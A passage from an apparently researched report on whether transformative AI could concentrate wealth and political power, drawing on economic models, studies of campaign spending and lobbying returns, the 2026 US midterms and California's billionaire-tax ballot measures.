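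Some critics ask why concentrated wealth should matter if everyone lives well. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports Tom Holden's objection that people care about unequal consumption, not unequal wealth. Mowshowitz would happily accept others owning whole galaxies in return for a thousand times his present wealth and a life without ageing. But he takes seriously the counterargument that enough wealth becomes power. A billionaire who lives modestly may add little to inequality in consumption but can still pay for a political campaign.

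Mowshowitz's larger complaint is that the whole argument depends on the unstated assumptions that humans will stay in control of AI and remain the main owners of capital, and that everyone will keep respecting property rights however large the holdings become. Thompson also finds it odd to imagine AI this capable under the property law of 2025. These doubts most weaken predictions about the distant future. They matter less for the next few decades if people still do much of the work and courts still enforce ownership.

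### When savers race for a share of AI labour

Some effects could begin before full automation, because people may save more to own a share of the AI labour. Caleb Maresca studies this in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, using the model described earlier, in which AI takes over all work and λ (lambda) sets how strongly each household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth. A household twice as rich as another gets the same amount of AI labour at λ = 0, twice as much at λ = 1, four times as much at λ = 2 and 16 times as much at λ = 4.

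Maresca used two forecasts of when such AI might arrive, one based on estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the other on predictions from the forecasting site Metaculus. He assumed that productivity would then grow by 30% a year. The table gives the one-year interest rate in the first year after people adopt these beliefs.

| λ | Cotra forecast | Metaculus forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
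| 1 | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 17.7% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 18.5% |

In the model, interest rates rise because capital brings both its ordinary return and a claim on future AI labour. Someone who lends money instead of buying capital gives up that claim and wants compensation. Most of the increase comes between λ = 0 and λ = 1, so even a proportional link between wealth and AI labour would be enough to start a race to accumulate wealth.

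In Maresca's model, however, every household has the same wealth and beliefs, so they all save more, consume less and end up with the same share of wealth as before. The model is therefore useful for studying the incentive to accumulate, but not for testing whether wealth actually concentrates. It also predicts that people would initially save about 80% of output, which Maresca himself calls extreme. Real families with no money to spare couldn't save more, so the same incentive might widen the gap between them and families who could.

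### Which part of the machine earns the money

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, separate AI software from the physical capital that runs it, such as chips and robots. Production needs both physical capital and cognitive work, and neither can easily replace the other. People and AI supply the cognitive work together, according to the formula

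S = (βHᵠ + (1 − β)AIᵠ)^(1/ᵠ),

where S is total cognitive work, H is human work, AI is work done by AI and β sets the weight of human work. The exponent, which they call ω (omega) and the formula shows as a raised φ, determines how well AI can replace people.

Suppose AI does a hundred times as much work as people and β is 0.5. If ω is −1, AI is a tool that needs people to use it, and people receive about 99% of the income from cognitive work because their work is the scarce input. If ω is 0.5, AI can do the work alone, and people receive about 9%.

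Growiec and his co-authors consider three stages:

- While AI is only a tool, its share of income rises for a time and then fades, and inequality returns towards its earlier level.
- If AI fully automates some essential tasks but not others, the rise in inequality may be larger and longer, but income eventually shifts back to people who do the remaining tasks.
- If AI can do every essential task, labour's share goes to zero and inequality of income comes to depend only on who owns physical capital.

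In the last case the income share of AI software also goes to zero, because developers can copy software onto any available chip, while chips and robots take resources to build. Inequality could temporarily rise above its long-run level, since even fewer people own leading AI software than own capital in general. How far it rises above that level depends partly on how much existing equipment AI can operate.

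These results indicate the direction of the effect but not its size. Growiec and colleagues assume that ownership of each kind of capital stays as unequal as it is now, so they leave out the differences in saving and returns on which Trammell and Patel's argument depends. They also assume that each input to production earns roughly what it contributes, with little monopoly profit.

The distinction between software and hardware affects what a government could do. A tax on the use of AI models might reduce inequality for a while, but would lose its effect as software earned a smaller share of income. Growiec and colleagues favour sharing out income from chips, robots and other capital. They also discuss "universal basic capital", which would give everyone a stake they could not sell. Of the policies they compare, it is the only one that directly makes ownership more equal, and ownership brings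 influence over companies.

### Who keeps the saving when AI replaces a worker

Suppose a firm replaces work that cost $100 with AI labour that costs $10 to provide. If many developers sell equally good AI, the price falls to about $10 and the firm saves $90. Competition between firms may then pass the saving on to customers. If one developer has no serious rival, it can charge nearly $100 and keep the $90. If models are cheap but chips are scarce, chip owners can raise their prices and take most of the $90.

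The history of computing suggests that customers might do well. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* points out that computers do an enormous amount of work but make up a small share of the economy, because each calculation costs almost nothing. Trammell and Patel add that most of the gains from railways went to people who traded goods over them, not to the track's owners. Developers of a new technology usually keep only a small part of its profits, though more than an average firm earns.

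For Carvalho, the answer depends on whether AI developers keep their advantage over competitors, which is more likely if the best AI continues to need enormous investment. The chips for Colossus, the supercomputer built by Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $3 billion to $4 billion by late 2024, with a tenfold expansion planned. Between 2013 and 2023, private investors put $335 billion into AI in the United States, $104 billion in China and $22 billion in the United Kingdom, the next largest. If developers keep their advantage, a few of them could charge close to the full value of the work their systems replace.

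Much cheaper training would make it easier for new companies to compete with established AI developers. DeepSeek, whose open models anyone can download and run, reportedly trained its V3 model in 55 days for $5.58 million, probably less than a tenth of what US companies had spent on comparable models. Competition from new companies would push the price of AI labour down towards the cost of running it.

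Even if AI models are cheap, large profits might go to the companies that build products on them, as happened with the internet. Carvalho thinks the market for these products could become even more concentrated than the market for internet services is today. A company with a slightly better product has usually had to hire and train people before it could serve many more customers, but with AI agents it could expand almost at once.

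Some companies could profit whether or not model developers have a lasting advantage over competitors. Google and Microsoft own data centres and leading business software. Google also develops its own models, and Microsoft has close ties to OpenAI. If competition lowered the price of models, such companies would pay less for an input to their other products.

Growiec and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that a handful of developers dominate the market for leading models because training costs are high and a finished model can spread quickly to all available hardware. They suspect that developers are charging low prices for now to grow. If so, today's prices are weak evidence of who will keep the savings once customers have dismissed staff and rebuilt their work around AI.

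### Who can afford to hire it

Open models have no licence fee, but running them still takes computing power. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* argues that openness alone may not spread power, because the best closed models may stay ahead and people may need capital to use or profit from the open ones. The retired teacher and the property developer can both download the same model, but only the developer can afford to run a thousand copies of it.

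Maresca's λ can describe the difference. If everyone can buy equally good AI labour at the same price and spends the same fraction of their wealth on it, λ is 1, because someone twice as rich buys twice as much. Bulk discounts, early access or better models for the largest customers would push it above 1. Free public access to computing would push it below 1, as would any limit on how much AI labour a person can usefully employ. Maresca thinks λ may be well above 1, because the richest have more market power and are better placed to deploy AI, but he doesn't measure it.

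Even at λ = 1, cheap AI labour wouldn't be equally available in any way that mattered to the teacher. OpenAI's figures showed that one researcher's coding agents can cost up to $23,000 a day. At that price, a household with $100,000 in savings could pay for about four days, while a fortune of $1 billion could pay for more than a century.

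## How much policy does money buy today?

In the two years before the 2000 election, US candidates, parties and political groups raised and spent about $3 billion on national campaigns. The federal government was then spending about $1.8 trillion a year, and its taxes and regulations affected far more money than that. If donors could buy even a small part of those decisions, they were paying very little for them. The economist Gordon Tullock pointed out this puzzle in 1972, and Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder tried to solve it in *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003).

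Companies and unions gave through political action committees (PACs), which could give a congressional candidate up to $10,000 per election cycle. Only about 4% of PAC contributions came close to that, so legal limits don't explain why donations were small. Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that most giving isn't an attempt to buy policy. Individuals, not special interests, were the main source of campaign money, and they gave more as their incomes rose, much as they would to a charity or a football club. Contributions had not grown appreciably as a share of the economy in over a century.

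The researchers also reviewed earlier studies of whether contributions buy legislators' votes, and only about one in four found that they do. A senator from a farming state may vote for farm subsidies and receive money from farmers, but would probably vote that way without the money. After accounting for differences among legislators and among their constituencies, the researchers found little relationship between contributions and votes.

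Campaigns have since become more expensive. Federal elections cost about $15 billion in 2024, or roughly 0.05% of national income, up from 0.03% in 2000. That is still tiny compared with the money at stake in government decisions. But billionaires now provide almost a fifth of campaign money, according to Krugman's figures, and it is harder to explain gifts of $50 million as something donors do just for enjoyment.

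### Why donors might hold back

The puzzle has several other explanations. A tax break for steelmakers helps every steelmaker, so each one would rather let the others pay for the campaign. It would be a crime for a politician to sign a contract to deliver a vote, so a donor can never be sure of getting anything in return. Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan suggest in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* that interest groups get much of their influence by threatening to fund a politician's opponent. If the threat works, they don't have to spend the money, so donation records show only a small part of their influence.

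Scarce labour may also help explain why political spending is low, but scarcity alone should push spending up. If only thirty people know a committee's members and its area of law really well, a company that has hired ten of them may gain little from spending another million dollars. But with trillions at stake, rival companies would bid up the pay of those thirty people until lobbying became extremely expensive. Low spending makes more sense if buyers can't tell who is good, if the best people won't do the work at any price, or if even excellent political work achieves little. AI labour could help with the first two problems but not the third.

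Lobbyists are paid partly for whom they know. *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, a 2012 paper by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, found that when a senator left office, the revenue of Washington lobbyists who had once worked for that senator fell by about 24%. They knew as much law as before but had lost a contact. An AI system could learn everything in a lobbyist's files, but it would not have the lobbyist's ten-year relationship with a senator.

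### Whose preferences become law

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page looked at policy outcomes instead of donations. They collected 1,779 national survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular policy change, and checked whether the government made that change within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th percentile, who earn more than nine in ten Americans do. They also recorded which of 43 powerful interest groups supported or opposed the change.

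When Gilens and Page looked at each group separately, policy changes that more of its members supported were more likely to happen. When they put all the groups into one statistical model, affluent people's preferences still mattered a lot, with a coefficient of 0.76, while middle-income people's preferences hardly mattered, with a coefficient of 0.03. A coefficient of 1 would mean that going from no support to full support raised the chance of a change by 100 percentage points. Changes happened about 18% of the time when a fifth of affluent people favoured them and about 45% of the time when four fifths did. Interest groups also had a clear effect, and business groups had a larger one than mass-membership groups.

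Critics then counted how often the two income groups disagreed. Omar Bashir did this in 2015, and J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien did it in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017). Majorities of both groups took the same side on 1,594 questions. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%. Coin tosses would produce a gap at least that large more than 40% of the time.

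Counting majorities ignores their size, so a policy that 51% of affluent people want counts the same as one that 90% want. Gilens and Page's model does use this information, but it has to separate the influence of affluent and middle-income Americans, whose opinions are very similar. Bashir used simulated data to show that the method can understate middle-income Americans' influence when the two groups' opinions are this similar. The model also explains only about 7% of the variation in which policy changes happened. The studies support the view that affluent Americans have more say than middle-income Americans, but not the view that middle-income Americans have none.

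None of these studies measures the influence of great wealth. A household at the 90th percentile earned about $146,000 in 2012, which a dentist married to a part-time teacher might earn. The very rich seem to disagree with the public more than such households do. When Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright interviewed wealthy people around Chicago, only 35% thought the federal government should spend whatever is necessary to give all children really good public schools, compared with 87% of the public. Affluent people also vote more and are more likely to know officials personally, so they would keep some of their influence even if nobody could donate.

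### What a donation gets

A field experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, published in 2016 as *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, gives better evidence of cause and effect. In 2013 an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local supporters about a bill. Kalla and Broockman randomly chose which offices would hear that the visitors were campaign donors and which would hear only that they were constituents.

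The share of offices offering a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff was 2.4% when the request described the visitors as constituents and 12.5% when it described them as donors. The exact ratio is uncertain because these percentages represent only about three and eight offices, respectively. When meetings with other senior staff were also counted, donors were between three and four times as likely to get one.

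The experiment shows that officials give donors more of their time, but it does not show that the meetings change votes. Access may matter more as AI labour gets cheaper, because anyone will be able to send a well-argued ten-page letter and no office will be able to read them all. Legislators will still have limited time for meetings, and donors may get more of it.

### Crypto and AI money in November 2026

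Super PACs from the cryptocurrency and AI industries spent $250 million on the November 2026 midterm elections, much more than is usual in campaigns. The largest crypto network, Fairshake, told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of its 93 races.

That success rate is a poor measure of what the money did. White (2026) points out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake gave to many candidates who were going to win anyway, partly to reward their loyalty. Its side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

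Crypto and AI super PACs backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted $74.7 million spent on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones. That imbalance is largely due to one Senate race in Ohio, which drew more than $64 million. In the other eleven races, the super PACs spent less than $11 million on the eight they lost and more than twice as much on the three they won.

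The crypto group Fairshake opposed Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, in two Ohio Senate races. It spent about $40 million against him in 2024, when he lost his seat, and took credit for his defeat. In 2026 it spent even more and Brown won. The main difference may have been the national mood, since Republicans did well in 2024 and Democrats did well in 2026. Democrats won all nine of the races the industries lost. The money might have moved both results several points against Brown without changing who won either time.

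In a 1994 study, the economist Steven Levitt compared US House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, which controls for much of the difference in their appeal. He found that extra campaign spending had a very small effect on the vote, whichever candidate spent it.

Crypto did better in primaries, where a party chooses its candidate. Its super PACs spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, and White counts $30.8 million of that behind winners. Primary voters can't rely on a party label, and many know little about the candidates, so they may learn something new from advertising. Even so, the PACs spent $10.3 million trying to stop Juliana Stratton from winning the Democratic Senate nomination in Illinois, and failed.

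AI companies did not agree on what they wanted. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law, ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Two AI networks spent $21.3 million on the race, one to elect Bores and the other to defeat him, and he lost. In the earlier worked example, the rich acted as a single side, but when they fund both sides of a contest, much of their money cancels out. The money can still shape the contest, because the dispute between AI companies then gets more attention than any other argument over AI.

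Political spending can also buy influence without changing who wins. A member of Congress from a safe seat who accepted Fairshake's support may be more willing to listen to crypto companies. According to White, much of Fairshake's influence in Congress came from legislators' fear of it, as Chamon and Kaplan's theory would predict. Brown's victory makes the threat less frightening in general elections, but legislators who expect a difficult primary still have reason to fear it.

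### Elon Musk as a donor

Elon Musk spent about $290 million on the 2024 elections, mostly to help Donald Trump. Trump won and then put Musk in charge of an effort to cut government spending. No one can know whether Trump would have lost without Musk's money, but Musk gained political influence by supporting him.

In April 2025 Musk and groups connected to him spent more than $20 million on an election for the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Democrats made Musk a main issue in the campaign, and the candidate he opposed, Susan Crawford, won by about 10 percentage points. Five months earlier, Trump had won the state by less than one point. Turnout is lower in spring elections, and the voters who do turn out have recently favoured Democrats, so Musk may not have caused the swing, but his money didn't prevent it.

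In 2026 Musk, the world's richest person, gave $10 million to a group backing Nate Morris for the Republican Senate nomination in Kentucky, but Andy Barr won it. White lists Barr among the crypto industry's successes.

### California votes on taxing wealth

California's Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, mostly to fund healthcare. Opponents, including rich people protecting their wealth, spent $378 million, more than ten times as much as supporters, according to Hwang (2026), in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*. Voters rejected the measure by 52.8% to 47.2%, based on the votes counted when the Associated Press declared the result.

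Californians voted on four other tax measures on the same day. Lost Coast Outpost's *Tax the Rich -- Sometimes* (2026) lists the results.

| Proposition | What it proposed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | A one-time tax on billionaires' wealth | Rejected |
| 41 | Rules on tax transparency, also meant to block Proposition 40 | Rejected |
| 42 | A ban on new taxes on personal assets and on retroactive taxes | Approved |
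| 43 | Making it harder for local governments to raise taxes | Rejected |
| 3 | Making an existing tax on high incomes permanent | Approved |

Technology billionaires had put Propositions 41 and 42 on the ballot to stop Proposition 40. Proposition 42 forbids new state taxes on the ownership of investments, retirement accounts, business interests and intellectual property, but not on real estate, according to The Jerusalem Post's *California voters pass ban on new personal property taxes*. On 13 November, the Associated Press declared that it had passed, with 51.3% of the vote and about 96% of ballots counted. The margin may still change slightly, because the deadline for certified results is 11 December, according to the California Secretary of State's *Election Results* (2026) page.

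Proposition 42 will last longer than an ordinary election victory. State legislators can't overrule it, so anyone who wants a wealth tax must first persuade voters to remove or replace the ban. The vote was close, but it has made it harder for the state to strengthen the equalising forces (d in the growth condition).

It's hard to say exactly what this cost. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026), in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*, report that billionaires put $159 million behind Proposition 42. California Secretary of State records (2026) list $128.0 million in contributions for it and $22.7 million against it by 22 October. These sums may overlap with the $378 million, because one committee both opposed Proposition 40 and supported Proposition 42. That committee alone raised more than $333 million, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced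 a major setback* (2026).

### Did the money defeat the tax?

Polls showed support for Proposition 40 falling by six points in the last two months before the vote. The tax would have passed if just under 3% of voters had switched from no to yes. So if the opposition campaign caused even half of the fall in support, it decided the result. Christian Grose, a political scientist quoted in Lost Coast Outpost, thinks the campaign worked.

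But Proposition 40 might have failed anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom, Planned Parenthood and the state's largest teachers' union all opposed it. Some Democrats disliked that almost all the money would go to healthcare, while other services could lose income tax revenue if billionaires moved away. Christopher (2026) found in *5 tax measures are on the California ballot* that Californians tend to reject new taxes, and that support for ballot measures often falls as voters hear the case against them.

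An earlier vote helps separate these explanations. In 2022 Californians voted on a tax on incomes above $2 million to fund electric vehicles and wildfire fighting. The ride-hailing company Lyft paid for most of the campaign in favour, which had more money than its opponents. Newsom opposed the tax, and it lost by 57.6% to 42.4%, a much larger margin than Proposition 40's. So a tax on the rich could fail in California without a huge campaign against it.

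The tax on high incomes is evidence in the other direction. *Billions on the line for schools as voters decide Prop. 3* (Jones, 2026) reports that Proposition 3 made permanent a tax on incomes above $371,000 that voters first approved in 2012. In 2016, 63% of voters chose to extend it. In 2026, Washington State voters also kept a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado voters approved higher rates for people with higher incomes. According to ABC News, the campaigns in those two states spent far less than the one over Proposition 40.

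One explanation is that taxes on the rich pass when billionaires don't spend heavily against them. Another is that voters are more comfortable taxing income than assets, and that billionaires spent most against the measure that threatened them most and was easiest to beat. The results fit either explanation because spending was not randomly assigned across the measures.

One side outspent the other by more than 10 to 1 but won only about 1.1 times as many votes. If the two sides were otherwise equally popular, the contest formula introduced earlier would put decisiveness, m, at no more than 0.05, which is close to no effect. But the formula treats vote share as the prize, whereas the winning side in a referendum gets everything. Money that moves few votes can therefore have a large effect on policy when opinion is almost evenly divided, and almost none when 60% of voters have already made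 up their minds.

The amount at stake also explains why billionaires would spend so much even if they doubted it would work. The union behind Proposition 40 expected it to raise $100 billion, so $378 million was less than 0.4% of that. Someone worth $100 billion would have owed $5 billion, so giving $50 million would be worthwhile for them if it raised the chance of defeating the tax by just over one percentage point, even if nobody else gave anything. A thousand people who each owed $5 million would have the same total to lose, but each would be tempted to let the others pay. Concentrating the same total wealth in fewer hands may therefore increase political spending, which would raise a, the effect of relative wealth on relative influence.

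### Stopping a policy and passing one

Research on ballot measures has long suggested that campaign spending is more effective at defeating measures than at passing them. In *The Populist Paradox* (1999), Elisabeth Gerber found that business groups could often defeat measures they disliked but had much less success passing their own. Voters who are unsure can vote no to keep things as they are, so opponents only have to raise doubts.

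Recent results in California mostly fit this pattern. In 2024, supporters of an $18 minimum wage raised $11.9 million and opponents raised $0.8 million, yet the measure lost. A rent control measure also lost that year, with $50.7 million for it and $125.1 million against it, according to Ballotpedia's *California 2024 ballot measures*. But money can also help pass a measure, as it probably did with Proposition 42.

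Simple comparisons may understate the effect of supporters' spending on ballot measures, because groups spend most on measures that would otherwise lose. In 2006, Thomas Stratmann tried to avoid this bias by comparing parts of California that saw different amounts of television advertising about the same measure. Each side's advertising won it votes, and supporters' advertisements worked at least as well as opponents'.

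Todd Rogers and Joel Middleton found stronger evidence in a 2008 field experiment in Oregon. A political group mailed voting guides to households in randomly chosen precincts, and the researchers compared the results with those in precincts that received none. The guides shifted votes both for and against ballot measures but didn't change turnout. The researchers estimated that two measures would have passed if the group hadn't campaigned against them.

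In Congress, blocking a change is easier than passing one, because a bill can fail in a committee, in either chamber or on the president's desk. In Gilens and Page's data, even when about 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. Rich people who are content with current taxes and rules therefore need less influence than people who want to change them. Rich people who want something new, such as a subsidy or a law that protects their market, face the same obstacles as everyone else.

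### Contests that nobody watches

Senate elections and a vote on taxing billionaires are among the most closely watched contests in American politics. Voters already hear about them from friends, newspapers and both campaigns, so another advertisement adds little. Field experiments generally find that campaigning changes more votes in primaries and ballot measures than in two-party general elections, but they don't establish how far AI can improve on those results.

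Most policy gets little public attention. An agency may spend a year deciding how to measure a chemical in drinking water, and perhaps only the companies that sell it will send experts to the hearings. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied rules on corporate takeovers in several rich countries. Managers usually got the rules they wanted while voters paid no attention, but lost this advantage when takeovers became a public controversy. Their influence came more from expertise that politicians needed than from campaign money.

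The 2026 elections are therefore a poor guide to what money buys in a regulatory hearing that gets little public attention. They also test spending on advertising, which companies can already buy in almost any quantity. A hearing requires skilled people to read the documents and write the replies. If a shortage of these people limits what money can do in politics, it probably matters most in such hearings.

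Publicity can also hurt a rich donor's cause. Musk's opponents in Wisconsin used his involvement to raise money and bring out voters, so some of his spending helped the other side. The billionaires in California were more careful. The public face of Proposition 42 included firefighters' and police unions, and its advertisements were about protecting pensions and retirement savings, as Yu and colleagues describe. AI could have written those advertisements very cheaply, but the campaign still needed the firefighters' consent to use their name.

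## How much wealth does political power bring?

California's billionaires spent money on Propositions 40 and 42 to protect fortunes they already had. For a lead in wealth to grow through politics, influence must also bring in money that its holder would not otherwise have earned. It can do so through lower taxes, rules that raise the value of what someone owns, public contracts, cheap loans, and barriers that keep rivals out. The growth condition combines these in b, the effect of relative influence on relative wealth.

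It is hard to measure b because nobody can observe what a company would have earned without its political connections. Profits are a poor guide, because a company may spend much of what it gains on maintaining those connections. Many researchers therefore study how share prices move on days when news suddenly makes a connection more or less valuable.

### What it was worth to know Suharto

Suharto's family amassed an estimated $15 billion to $35 billion during his 31 years in power in Indonesia, according to *Does Democratization Promote Competition?*. In *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001), Raymond Fisman studied how much the business groups around Suharto gained. Consultants in Jakarta had rated the 25 largest groups from 1 to 5 by how much their profits depended on political connections, and the companies of Suharto's children all scored 5. Fisman followed 79 companies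 from these groups through six episodes between 1995 and 1997 in which rumours about Suharto's health reached the stock exchange.

In all six episodes, the more dependent companies did worse. For every 1% that the market fell, a company fell about 0.28 percentage points more for each step up the scale. Fisman asked investment bankers how far the market would drop if Suharto suddenly died, and the most common answer was 20%. In a drop of that size, the most dependent companies would have fallen about 23 percentage points more than the least dependent ones.

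The 23-point figure relies on the bankers' guess and, as Fisman says, goes well beyond the data. The basic pattern is more solid, because dependent companies were not just more sensitive to bad news in general. They fell no further than others when Indonesia floated its currency in August 1997. But if a fifth or more of a company's value depends on one man's health, the owner can lose that value suddenly.

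### A return of 22,000%

In 2004 Congress let US companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of up to 35%. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, found that companies saved more than $220 in tax for every $1 they had spent on lobbying. The drug maker Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and gained more than $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009).

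This figure is weak evidence about lobbying in general, because it comes from a campaign that succeeded. Companies lobbied for another such tax break in 2009 and didn't get it. Mazza told the newspaper that nobody knows whether the 2004 return is normal, though he thought the estimate was conservative because it counted everything the companies spent on tax lobbying in those years.

The circumstances were also unusual. The World Trade Organization had ruled a US export subsidy illegal, and the European Union was imposing tariffs until Congress ended it. Ending the subsidy would save about $50 billion, which Congress could then use for other corporate tax relief. Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, argue that such relief had little chance of passing before this money became available.

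Chen and her co-authors also tried to estimate what an extra dollar of lobbying achieved, instead of dividing total savings by total spending. An additional $1 million of lobbying was associated with about $32 million in tax savings, roughly a seventh of the earlier figure. They designed their method to give an upper bound, but even that may overstate the gain, because companies could postpone US tax by leaving profits abroad and might never have paid some of the tax they "saved".

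Wealth can also grow slowly even when lobbying earns a high return. If a company worth $50 billion spends $1 million on lobbying and gains $220 million, its value rises by less than half a percent, and it can't expect the same return on a second million.

Karam Kang (2015) followed 538 energy policies through the US Congress of 2007–8, whether or not they became law, which avoided the problem of studying only a success. On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points, partly because supporters and opponents cancelled each other out. Without any rivals, a group would have had to spend at least $3 million to change the chance by 1.2 points. At that price, lobbying pays if the policy is worth more than $250 million to the group. Many energy policies were worth far more, so Kang still estimates average returns of 137% to 152%, which are good but far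 below 22,000%.

### What the richest Americans pay in tax

Lobbying studies measure what companies gain from particular laws, while tax rates show more broadly how government treats the very rich. *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* (Balkir, Saez and colleagues, 2025) matched the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans to their tax returns and those of their businesses. It counted an owner's share of company profits as income even if the company paid no dividend. On this measure, the 400 paid about 30% of their income in tax between 2010 and 2017, much like the population as a whole. In 2018–20 their rate fell to the 24% that Krugman cites, while the population's average stayed at 30%.

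Most of the fall followed the 2017 tax law, which cut the federal corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% and let businesses deduct the full cost of new equipment at once. That deduction let many businesses owned by the top 400 report a loss for tax purposes while making a profit in their own accounts, and some owners could deduct that loss from their other income.

The lower tax rate after 2017 left the top 400 with roughly an extra 0.3% of their wealth each year. Taxes took 1.3% of their wealth a year in 2018–20, and would have taken about 1.6% at the old rate of 30%. The difference is about ten times what the group paid in estate and gift taxes. But the top 400's share of US household wealth rose from 0.9% in 1982 to 4.1% in 2025, so their wealth grew about 3.6% a year faster than total household wealth. A gain of 0.3% a year would explain only about a tenth of that faster growth. Other policies,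 such as weak competition law, may have contributed more, but tax rates don't reflect their effects.

Economists disagree about these tax rates. David Splinter, whom the Tax Foundation identifies as an economist at Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, spread each family's fortune across several tax returns, added missing taxes and removed what he considers double-counted income. His rate for the top 400 is 13 percentage points above the population average, according to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter on how much tax billionaires pay* (2025). Balkir and her co-authors' result also depends on how they define income. If a rise in wealth counts as income, the top 400 paid 21.2% in tax over 2010–19 and the whole population paid 21.5%.

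Both sides find that people with the greatest wealth pay a lower tax rate than people with the highest incomes. Splinter considers this unsurprising in a system that taxes income rather than wealth. Neither set of figures shows why Congress passed the 2017 tax law. Rich people's influence may have helped it pass, but many politicians also believed that lower corporate taxes would increase investment.

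### Rules, contracts and tariffs

Officials can favour a company without changing any tax. On 10 March 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US stock markets, moved the power to open investigations from its nonpartisan enforcement director to its three commissioners, two of whom were Republican appointees. *The Market Value of Political Alignment* (Hafeez, Tosun and Eshraghi, 2026) found that over the next three days, companies whose chief executives donated mainly to Republicans gained about 0.7%, or $139 million for a company of average size. The gain was larger for companies at greater risk of accounting misconduct, which suggests that investors expected leniency. Companies whose chief executives leaned Democratic suffered no clear loss.

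Governments can reward donors with public contracts. When a candidate from Brazil's ruling Workers' Party won a seat in Congress, public-works companies that had donated to the candidate could expect extra contracts worth at least 14 times their donations. Public banks can also favour politically connected firms when they lend. In a 2005 study of Pakistan, Asim Khwaja and Atif Mian found that such firms borrowed 45% more than others and defaulted 50% more often, and that only government banks gave them this special treatment.

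An exemption from a tariff can give one importer an advantage over others. From 2018 the first Trump administration taxed Chinese imports and let companies apply for exemptions. In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee and colleagues compared the applicants' political ties. In a brief for the Cato Institute, they report that the government approved 1,022 applications and rejected 5,993, an approval rate of 14.6%. Larger donations to Republicans raised a company's chance of approval by about 4 percentage points, and similarly larger donations to Democrats lowered it by 3.4 points. An exemption added about $51 million to the value of the median company.

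### Connections that bring nothing

Fisman later tried a similar test in the United States and got a very different result. *Estimating the value of connections to Vice-President Cheney* (Fisman, Fisman and colleagues, 2012) looked at companies whose board members had ties to Dick Cheney. Their share prices did not react to Cheney's heart attacks, his surprise selection as the vice-presidential candidate or changes in the odds of a war in Iraq. The paper estimates the value of these ties as zero, with little uncertainty, and attributes this to US institutions.

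Donations to legislators also seem to bring companies little. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch, writing for the Cato Institute, studied nearly 3,000 companies and nearly 19,000 elections. Companies that had backed a candidate who barely won did no better on the stock market than those that had backed one who barely lost. The researchers could rule out an average gain of more than 0.3% of a company's value. But for a company worth $20 billion, 0.3% is $60 million, or 6,000 times the $10,000 that a PAC could give a candidate. The study therefore shows that one friendly legislator doesn't make a company much richer, but donations could still be a good investment.

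Akey's *Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (2013) found a much larger gap, of 1.7% to 6.8% of company value, around close special elections. These take place outside the normal calendar, so their effects aren't mixed with those of other elections, but there are few of them, and a small sample can easily produce a large estimate by chance. Political connections can also lower a company's value. *Power, Scrutiny, and Congressmen's Favoritism for Friends' Firms* reports that when a politician narrowly won a seat in Congress, the companies of former classmates lost 3.2% of their value within a week, because higher office brought closer scrutiny.

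How much one official can decide alone may explain much of the difference between these findings. Suharto could grant a monopoly and a trade office could approve an exemption, but a member of Congress needs hundreds of colleagues to vote with them to pass a law. If so, b grows when governments replace general laws with case-by-case decisions, even if nobody spends more on politics.

### What AI companies have won so far

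AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The organisation, which campaigns for limits on money in politics, says the industry's earlier spending on the Trump administration produced clear "returns". It values OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. A policy that made both companies 1% more valuable would be worth almost $20 billion, so the $180 million would pay for itself if it raised the chance of such a policy by about one percentage point.

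The industry's record is mixed, especially on its attempts to override state AI laws.

| Measure | What happened | Who would gain most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten-year freeze on state AI laws | The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a tax bill in July 2025 | AI developers in general |
| Federal lawsuits against state AI laws | President Trump ordered the Justice Department to prepare them in December 2025 | AI developers in general |
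| Three-year override of state laws on AI development | Two House members published a draft bill in June 2026 | AI developers in general |
| Faster permits for data centres | Trump signed an order in July 2025 | Data-centre builders and their suppliers |
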